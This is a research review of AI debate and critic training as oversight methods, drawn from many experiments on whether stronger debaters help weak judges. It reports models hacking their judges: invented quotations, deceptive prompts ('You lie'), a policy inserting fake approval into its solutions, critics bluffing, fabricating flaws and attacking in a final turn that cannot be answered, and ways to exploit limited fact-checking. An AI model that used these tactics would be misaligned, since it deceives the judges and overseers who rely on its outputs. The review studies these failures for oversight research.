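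The human results come from 21 people who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Letting them question the debaters between rounds did not make them more accurate. Their more confident verdicts were more often right, though. In debates without such questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. After debates, 67% of mistakes happened because the correct side had chosen poor quotations. After consultancies, 74% of mistakes happened because people could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the passage that would have settled the question.

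The main human experiment used only one, highly persuasive debater, so it cannot show how accuracy changes with persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with two weaker debaters, which model judges rated 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main debater. People were less accurate with both than with the main debater. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart, while the better one was only 62 points below the main debater, so ratings from model judges are evidently only a rough guide to what persuades people.

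### What the verified quotations do

The judge in these debates knew which quotations really came from the story. To find out how much that mattered, Khan and colleagues tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, and both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, so what the debaters added in their own words helped the wrong side more than the right one.

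The stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones invented quotations more often. So in this tournament, being persuasive partly meant being good at finding real evidence. But the judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran debates on the same kind of reading questions without marking which quotations were genuine. They evolved the model's instructions and left its weights unchanged. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. The deception prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". In each of 20 generations, they ran debates between the prompts, removed the worse-performing half of each family, and had a language model write new versions based on the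 rest.

In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, prompts with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on unseen questions, with a correlation of 0.89. This is limited support for Khan and colleagues because the run used only ten questions. The team also deliberately kept the worst prompts in one family, called "inept persuasion", as a control. Including them could produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness made no difference to accuracy among competent debaters.

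Reedi and colleagues also evolved pairs of prompts for truth, by rewarding a pair when the judge reached the correct answer. They then measured how much accuracy dropped from the questions used for evolution to new ones. In the most extreme case, with three questions and the smallest model, accuracy dropped by 11.7 points for prompts evolved for truth and rose by 2.3 for prompts evolved for persuasion. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it cannot overfit to them, and a small drop does not by itself show high accuracy. But the prompts evolved for persuasion also often matched or exceeded those evolved for truth in accuracy on new questions.

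But the evolution also improved the deceptive prompts. In an example with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. By then, a typical deceptive prompt told the debater to pose as the leading authority and claim that experts overwhelmingly agreed. Two generations are too few to show whether deceptive strategies would have stayed ahead. Reedi and colleagues still advise against optimizing for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception.

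### Length, extra rounds and the limits of best-of-n

The judge in Khan and colleagues' tournament also gave higher ratings to debaters that wrote 200 or 300 words than to those that wrote 100, so critique-and-refinement at first seemed to work partly because it lengthened arguments. The researchers therefore rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. To reduce position bias, they also showed the judge every debate twice, with the order swapped. Their positive result therefore applies to debates in which they had already blocked some of the easiest ways to exploit the judge.

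The optimization was also mild. GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped improving after n = 16, although the n = 32 drafts were also sampled more randomly, so the two settings differ in more than n. By the bound given earlier, choosing one of 16 drafts in each of three rounds shifts a debater's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 5.5, and RL can shift it much further.

Optimizing arguments more closely for the judge's preferences did not reduce accuracy within this range. When Khan and colleagues replaced the preference model with GPT-4-Base, whose preferences differed from the judge's, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debater's rating. If best-of-n had mainly selected arguments that tricked the judge, accuracy should have been higher with the mismatched preference model.

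Adding rounds of debate did not always help either. In debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed steady, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Longer debates give the correct side more chances to reply, but they also give a weak judge more text to follow and the wrong side more chances to confuse it.

Finally, the choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than best-of-n or critique-and-refinement did. Much of the upward trend in accuracy thus comes from comparing weaker models with stronger ones. A stronger model may understand the story better as well as argue better, so the trend is not purely an effect of optimization for approval.

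### Training debaters to win

Training one model to win debates is a more direct test. Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, had already tried this with Claude 2, as described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of the model each wrote a single argument with verified quotations, without seeing the other's. Each copy's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. Reinforcement learning made the debaters more persuasive, and adding best-of-n sampling made them more persuasive still.

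Stronger debaters did not make the judge clearly more accurate, but training the judge on the correct answers while the debaters were learning did help. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge that saw the questions and answers but not the arguments received the same training and stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had become better at using the arguments. This method requires known correct answers, which a developer won't have for the hardest questions. Radhakrishnan suggests training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training debaters on new tasks.

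In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training only the debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read whole stories and trained it to imitate earlier debates. The model then debated itself, writing two versions of its speech at each turn. The researchers continued the debate from both versions and scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the end. They used these scores to set the preferences for DPO.

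The trained model won 67% of debates against earlier and later versions of itself, up from 31% before DPO. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated a copy of itself than when the untrained model did. The trained model's speeches also contained 96% more quoted words. The researchers never rewarded the model for helping the judge find the correct answer, so the improvement in accuracy came from competing for the judge's approval.

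A consultant trained in the same way got the judge to accept its answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultant seems to have used fewer quotations as training went on, and by the end 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated its first. Its methods also transferred poorly to another judge. Across stages of training, the consultants' win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.98 for the debaters. This suggests that the consultant was learning what convinced one particular judge, as in other cases of judge hacking.

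### Why consultancy looks so bad

In a consultancy experiment, a high approval rate limits the judge's accuracy. Suppose the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts its answer in 90% of all cases. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so it can be correct at most 60% of the time. If the judge accepts a share w ≥ 0.5 of the answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w. Debate has no such limit, because the judge picks a winner every time and can always pick the side with the correct answer.

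Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Some of the fall in accuracy with stronger consultants therefore came from the judge's tendency to agree with whichever consultant it heard. Arnesen and colleagues reduced this tendency by fine-tuning their judge on human verdicts, and in their experiment consultancy training neither reduced nor improved the judge's accuracy.

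A judge who hears only one side can still be misled. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a consultant raised model judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change when it argued for the truth, but sharply lowered it when it argued for a falsehood. Accuracy was steadier with debate. But hearing a debate differs from hearing a one-sided case in several ways, and the comparison alone cannot show which difference matters.

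### Does refutation help?

Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences by adding two stronger forms of consultancy. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training:

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
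| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Seeing both sides together accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate. The other 2 points may come from refutation or from training the debaters against an opponent, since the consultants never had one. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates.

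The other studies support the same conclusion. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in 2024 Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In these experiments, judges seem to have benefited more from comparing two collections of evidence than from hearing lies exposed. The claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie has therefore had little direct testing.

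Refutation may matter more when the debaters are good at it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited people to debate, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. For how well they responded to their opponents, judges gave the human debaters 2.5 out of 5 and GPT-4 1.6. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

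### Debaters that are bad at lying

Training for honesty may handicap the copy of the model that has to defend the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer, so they adjusted the prompts and the choice of wrong answers to reduce this. They warn, as do Kenton and colleagues, that their results might not hold for models without honesty training.

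Experiments by Michael and colleagues suggest how large GPT-4's handicap was. People judged every session, answering the same kind of questions about a story they could see only through verified excerpts.

| Expert | Debate | Consultancy | Consultancy when the expert argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |

In consultancies where the consultant had to lie, people fooled the judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 lied (87%) than when it told the truth (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to recognize and judges stayed suspicious even when it was honest.

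When the experts were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, and Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern with models. But the earlier experiment compared only two kinds of expert, humans and GPT-4, and neither change was statistically significant. (The difference between human debate and human consultancy was significant, with p = 0.04.) The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness, because GPT-4 provided less than half as much new quoted text per round as the humans did and kept repeating itself.

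A model may also believe an answer that the answer key marks as wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's own views affect its debating, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models for their views several times and kept only the questions that the models answered consistently. The models won more debates when they defended the view they had already expressed. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments in pairs, it rated those against a model's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The disadvantage of arguing against one's own view is therefore hard to attribute to weak writing. It could shrink if training for persuasion teaches models to defend any view equally well.

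### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results extend to questions where the judge lacks ability but not information. They used nine sets of questions, three with articles hidden from the judge and six without. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was alone (p = 0.037), made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini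 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters could add little to what it already knew.

Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strengths. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer seemed to grow slightly. On tasks where nothing was hidden, the debaters had similar persuasiveness ratings and there was no clear trend in accuracy. Best-of-4 selection raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy, which the researchers call a mildly negative sign for training by debate. But their debater chose among its own drafts, so selection may have fitted its arguments to the judge less closely than in Khan and colleagues' tournament.

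They also compared debate and consultancy when a model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. In debate, judges rejected that answer much more often when it was wrong, but also accepted it somewhat less often when it was right. Having an opponent therefore made judges more sceptical of both right and wrong answers.

Results with more recent models are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with no text hidden from the judge. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, but did not improve after a consultancy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). People began below 50% because many held false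 beliefs about the topics, so they had more room to improve than the models, which already knew most of the answers.

### What could explain the different results

| Study | What made the debaters stronger | Judge accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Better models, best-of-n, critiques | Rose |
| Radhakrishnan | RL and best-of-n | No clear change |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Self-play training | Rose by 4 points |
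| Reedi and colleagues | Evolved prompts | Rose in a run with ten questions |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), text hidden | Better models | Rose modestly |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), nothing hidden | Better models | No clear change |
| Michael and colleagues | People instead of GPT-4 | 78% → 84%, not significant |

When both sides were equally strong, no study in the table found that stronger debaters made the judge clearly less accurate. How much accuracy improved seems to depend partly on how widely the debaters varied in skill. The weakest in Khan and colleagues' tournament invented quotations and misused evidence, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Arnesen and colleagues note that the trend is much less clear among debaters at GPT-4's level. Radhakrishnan started with a fairly capable model and changed only its training, which might explain why accuracy hardly moved.

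Hidden text also matters, because a better debater can supply better passages from it. When nothing is hidden from the judge, a debater helps only by pointing out something that the judge would miss but can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar condition with programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. The critics were free to agree with the answer, so Elasky and colleagues caution that the condition may not carry over to debates where the sides are assigned.

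Whether the debaters are equally strong also matters. Radhakrishnan found that accuracy depended heavily on the difference between their ratings. With a truth advantage of 200 points, the judge should be right 76% of the time if the debaters are equally strong, 64% if the model defending the wrong answer is 100 points stronger overall, and 50% if that model is 200 points stronger.

The largest remaining uncertainty is how a judge's accuracy would change under much stronger optimization. Best-of-16 and two rounds of DPO may not be enough to discover the most effective ways to mislead a judge. Michael and colleagues raise the same concern about their human debaters, who may have missed dishonest strategies that work or given up on them too early. Finding such strategies takes longer training against a fixed judge. Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2026, with a weaker model as the judge and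 a proposer that chose its own answers.

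## Does training a critic alongside the model keep the judge reliable?

In most of the debates described so far, the researchers told each model which answer to defend. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy picked its own answer, and a critic trained alongside it had to attack that answer even if nothing was wrong with it. For the baseline, they trained the same policy on the judge's approval without a critic.

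The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that but passed it after a little training, so for most of the experiment the judge was assessing a model that was better at the problems than it was.

### One model in both roles

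The same network played the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. It could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. The two roles split one point according to the judge's eight votes.

For each problem, the training procedure picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it and played each version through to a verdict. It then reinforced the versions that earned more reward than the others. About half of each batch therefore trained the model to solve problems, and the other half to criticize solutions. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and longer ones lost reward in proportion to the excess.

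Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is close to zero when the judge accepts almost everything or rejects almost everything, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

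### What changed with a critic

In the baseline, which had no critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward kept rising. For example, one problem late in training described a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile, and asked how many typing orders were possible after lunch. The policy wrongly assumed that the ninth letter always arrived just after the secretary had typed the eighth. It then filled its solution with invented approval, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name from the prompts. The judge called the reasoning sound and accepted the answer.

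With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's late solutions no longer contained tricks of this kind. The policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed. It also reached a higher accuracy:

| Reward used in training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
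| Gold labels | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on gold labels. The two-point difference is small, and the 45% estimate depends on a single training run with gold labels. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the debate runs had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

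The baseline's accuracy declined after its peak, while accuracy with a critic levelled off around 40% of the way through training and remained steady. This difference matters more in practice than the peak accuracies. The table compares each method at its peak, so a developer without gold labels to identify the peak would probably get less than 72.6% from the baseline.

However, debate training put less pressure on the policy's solutions than the other method did. It used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower learning may account for some of the delay in hacking, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

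Another result may explain why policies learn to hack judges so readily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded with gold labels did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for the policy rewarded with the judge's approval, so learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning the mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to hack the judge on even a few problems could affect a policy's answers to many others.

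### What the critic learned

Under the standard prompt, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and attacked only errors that mattered. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because every vote for the proposer reduced its reward. Prompting it instead for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

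Some of the resulting criticism was very good. In one problem, the proposer had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers. It correctly treated the numbers as the roots of a cubic equation, but then assumed that a necessary condition for three real roots was also sufficient. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real root at the claimed minimum, so no three positive numbers can attain it. The judge ruled against the solution.

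The critic also objected to ambiguities in the problems' wording, such as whether a number had to be real. This sometimes won it a vote or two but rarely a majority. In cross-play tests, where each version of the critic faced proposers from slightly earlier and later in training, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training steps.

The experiment needed a word limit to work. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict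 the players.

The four debate runs covered all three word limits and had similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the policy's accuracy remained stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with the weakened judge described earlier, which was unlikely to solve the problems alone and so had to rely on the players. The critic exploited this by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question, and writing in capital letters. Its valid objections were almost all about copying errors. The judge was easy to sway, but it was still more reliable than with no critic.

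Adding a third turn, in which the proposer could answer the critique, made the weakened judge more reliable again. Policy accuracy was nearly as high as with the standard judge and a critic but no rebuttal. The rebuttals were poorly argued, full of bold type and accusations against the critic, but the judge went back to discussing the mathematics in its short verdicts. With the standard judge, the extra turn made no difference. A rebuttal therefore seems to help most when the critic could otherwise fool the judge by bluffing.

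The researchers also told the proposer to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The policy stopped following this instruction during training, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. In contrast, a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. Yet the policy became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

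### When the judge starts rejecting right answers

The same separation between the judge's reliability and the policy's accuracy is much clearer in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct was both proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. In one version, the proposer offered a solution and the critic attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic gave the final response.

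Policy accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final policy accuracy for both versions of debate was between the levels reached by training with no critic and training on gold labels, as the experimenters had expected. But in the longer version, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected a growing number of correct answers.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution, good or bad, in harsh language. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The decline was slower and less extreme when a copy of the Qwen model served as judge. These results come from one run of each version, so the differences in policy accuracy are uncertain, but the critic's tactics were clear from the transcripts.

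It may seem odd that a policy can improve while its judge gets worse. RL compares the rewards for several answers to the same problem, so the policy can learn as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones on average. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point: a judge's verdicts need only be consistently informative on average, like any imperfect reward. Here is an invented example with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

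| | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 19 | 1 |
| Judge accuracy | 79% | 43% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.975 | 0.30 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The lenient judge, which the proposer fools, is much more accurate than the harsh judge, which the critic fools. But the lenient judge's rewards for right and wrong answers differ by only 0.025, so the policy gains almost nothing by being right. The harsh judge gets most of its verdicts wrong, yet its reward is 0.25 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This makes it more useful for training, and the Matthews correlation, unlike accuracy, ranks it higher.

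The two kinds of mistake also affect training differently. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But too many rejections also cause problems. If the critic wins every time, all the answers to a problem earn zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. If it wins nearly every time, the few answers that survive may have done so more because of their style than because they were right.

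### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable if its attacks make the proposer's answers more accurate, because after training a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth of the case.

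That reasoning works if the developer needs only the policy, but not if the judge will also check answers for users. A judge that has learned nothing will reject many good answers when the critic claims flaws that aren't there. The team was disappointed by the critic's use of capital letters and its claims of "irrefutable" flaws, and lists hacking in later turns as a main problem to solve.

The network that learned to bluff as a critic also answers users. Wei and colleagues found that training a simulated prosecutor to persuade a juror led it to fabricate more in unrelated conversations, so discarding the critic's turns may not stop the model from bluffing to users. Kenton and colleagues hope that accurate rewards will keep bad behaviour in one task from spreading to others, but a reward for a false critique is not accurate. They leave the effects of debate training on deception to future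 work. Using separate networks for the two roles would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

### Searching a tree of solutions and critiques

Training runs like these are expensive and change many things at once. Arcadia Alignment instead used best-of-n to vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. For each question, the group built a tree:

1. The proposer wrote 50 solutions.
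2. The critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
3. The judge read every complete exchange and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was right. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
4. For each solution, the group calculated the score it would expect against a critic that picks the most damaging of m critiques.
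5. Using those scores, it calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it picked the best of n, and how often that solution was right.

Steps 4 and 5 use the earlier ranking formula, so one pool of text can represent weak or strong players on either side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. The group chose programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in the language Lean that Sonnet could solve between 5% and 60% of the time. The full tree with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions.

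An invented example with two solutions shows how a critic can change the choice:

| Solution | Score with no critic | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Right but clumsy | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

With no critic, the proposer submits the wrong solution. Averaging over ordinary critiques is enough to put the right solution ahead. Picking the most damaging critique widens that lead but doesn't change which solution the proposer submits.

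The results followed this pattern. On the programming problems with no critic, choosing the best of 20 solutions instead of using a single one raised the judge's approval but lowered the policy's accuracy. An ordinary critic removed that effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so the judge's approval was a useful guide there. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal hurt, and giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

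Optimizing the critic brought no clear gain on any of the three tasks. In a follow-up analysis, a member of the group measured the benefit of averaging over many critiques separately from the benefit of choosing the harshest one. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had very little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. But selecting from a fixed pool makes estimates noisier as n and m grow, so the method would miss a small benefit from a better critic.

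### One critique that worked

A stronger critic helped on half of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input for which the program gave the wrong output. In one problem, the program had to output the expected number of steps for a random walker to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single example in the question.

In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula matched them, and the judge's score was 0.59 in favour of the solution. In a strong critique, the critic tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4, and the judge's score fell to zero.

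The formula is indeed wrong for that case, but the right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an arm, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other arm. The critic had found a real counterexample but miscalculated the answer, and a judge that gave only a one-word verdict accepted it anyway. The same judge might well have accepted a false counterexample to a correct program if the critic had stated it just as confidently. On another problem, where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, optimizing the critic lowered the policy's accuracy.

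### Does the critic need to learn too?

The evidence on fixed critics conflicts. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a critic that only followed a prompt did about as well as an optimized one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training against a frozen critic worked no better than training with no critic, and allowing draws didn't help either. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the policy. In *RLAC*, Wu (2026) also found that critics that learn during training worked better than fixed ones for factual writing and programming. But that method also verifies outputs, so its critics have to do more than persuade a judge.

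The amount of optimization could explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives a proposer little chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. RL over thousands of problems could teach the proposer which kinds of error the critic never mentions, but a critic trained alongside it can adapt. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a better critic may matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

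Training both players doesn't guarantee a good result. Guan and Hou's prover-estimator debates failed even though they had trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the ideal players in the theory and the players that gradient-based training can find. Both players were models with only 1 billion parameters, reading passages of several thousand words, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

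### Judges that check and judges that repeat

Whether a critic can help depends on how the judge uses the critique. Elasky and colleagues studied this without any training. They compared a setup where critics could agree or disagree with the proposer to one where the proposer defended its own answer with no opponent.

They measured the judge with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had verified the answer itself instead of summarizing what the players said:

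| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge verified the answer, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

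In the first three pairings, where debate succeeded, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The false positive rate in these pairings fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the last two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less when it had a critique. Either difference could explain why debate failed there, and five pairings are too few to tell which one did. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing improved by 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

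A later update makes the judge's checking look less impressive. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly. For the stronger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that much of the time the judge was probably agreeing with the critic without checking. The earlier review covered only correct verdicts, so it could not show how the judge behaved when a critic misled it. Problems on which the critic fails are probably also harder, which would explain some of the drop.

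The update also added mathematics problems, where the measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, macro-F1 was 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after the proposer defended its answer alone, and 0.750 when the judge saw the solution with no further argument. The critic apparently only undid the harm from one-sided advocacy. With the stronger Qwen pairing, debate also beat the bare solution, 0.690 to 0.641.

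Rebuttals added little in any of these tests. In the three successful pairings from the first study, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. This is consistent with the benefit that Kenton and colleagues found with a weakened judge, because the critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree and had never trained to win, so rebuttals had less bluffing to expose.

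### Too little fact-checking can mislead the judge

A small experiment suggests that letting a judge check a few claims to counter bluffing can do more harm than letting it check none. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about invented countries, each arguing an assigned side. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of the countries, but the judge could ask another model whether the text supported a particular claim.

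| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from faulty checks. In one case, it had a checking model verify whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but did not mention a dispute, and the checking model returned "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of that debater's case.

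The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, and a better checking model would have prevented many of the larger judge's errors. The smaller judge's mistake is harder to fix, and training could make it more common. A policy or critic could learn which claims a judge tends to check, fill its argument with true statements of that kind, and put its false step in a claim the judge is unlikely to check.

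### Why the training experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues found that a critic kept the judge reliable, while in the Qwen experiment the critic became the one who hacked it. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Policy starts at below 67% accuracy | Policy had largely mastered them before training |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning at length | Llama 3.1 8B |
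| Space for criticism | One turn of 50 to 150 words | One or two turns of up to 768 tokens each |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer | Rejects more and more right answers |
| Policy accuracy | Rises, then holds | Rises |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems when it had room to reason, which they think is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Difficulty also affects what a critic can gain by being honest. If a third of the solutions are wrong, the critic can win a good share of the reward by finding real errors. As the proposer approaches perfect accuracy, the critic can win only by getting the judge to reject correct answers. But no experiment has varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

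The evidence about judges and word limits is stronger because Kenton and colleagues varied both within their own set-up. Their critic began to invent quotations when they weakened the judge, and it won almost every debate when they removed the word limit. The critic in the Qwen experiment faced a weak judge and could write around 570 words per turn, nearly four times the longest limit Kenton and colleagues tried. In the version where the judge did worst, the critic also spoke last.

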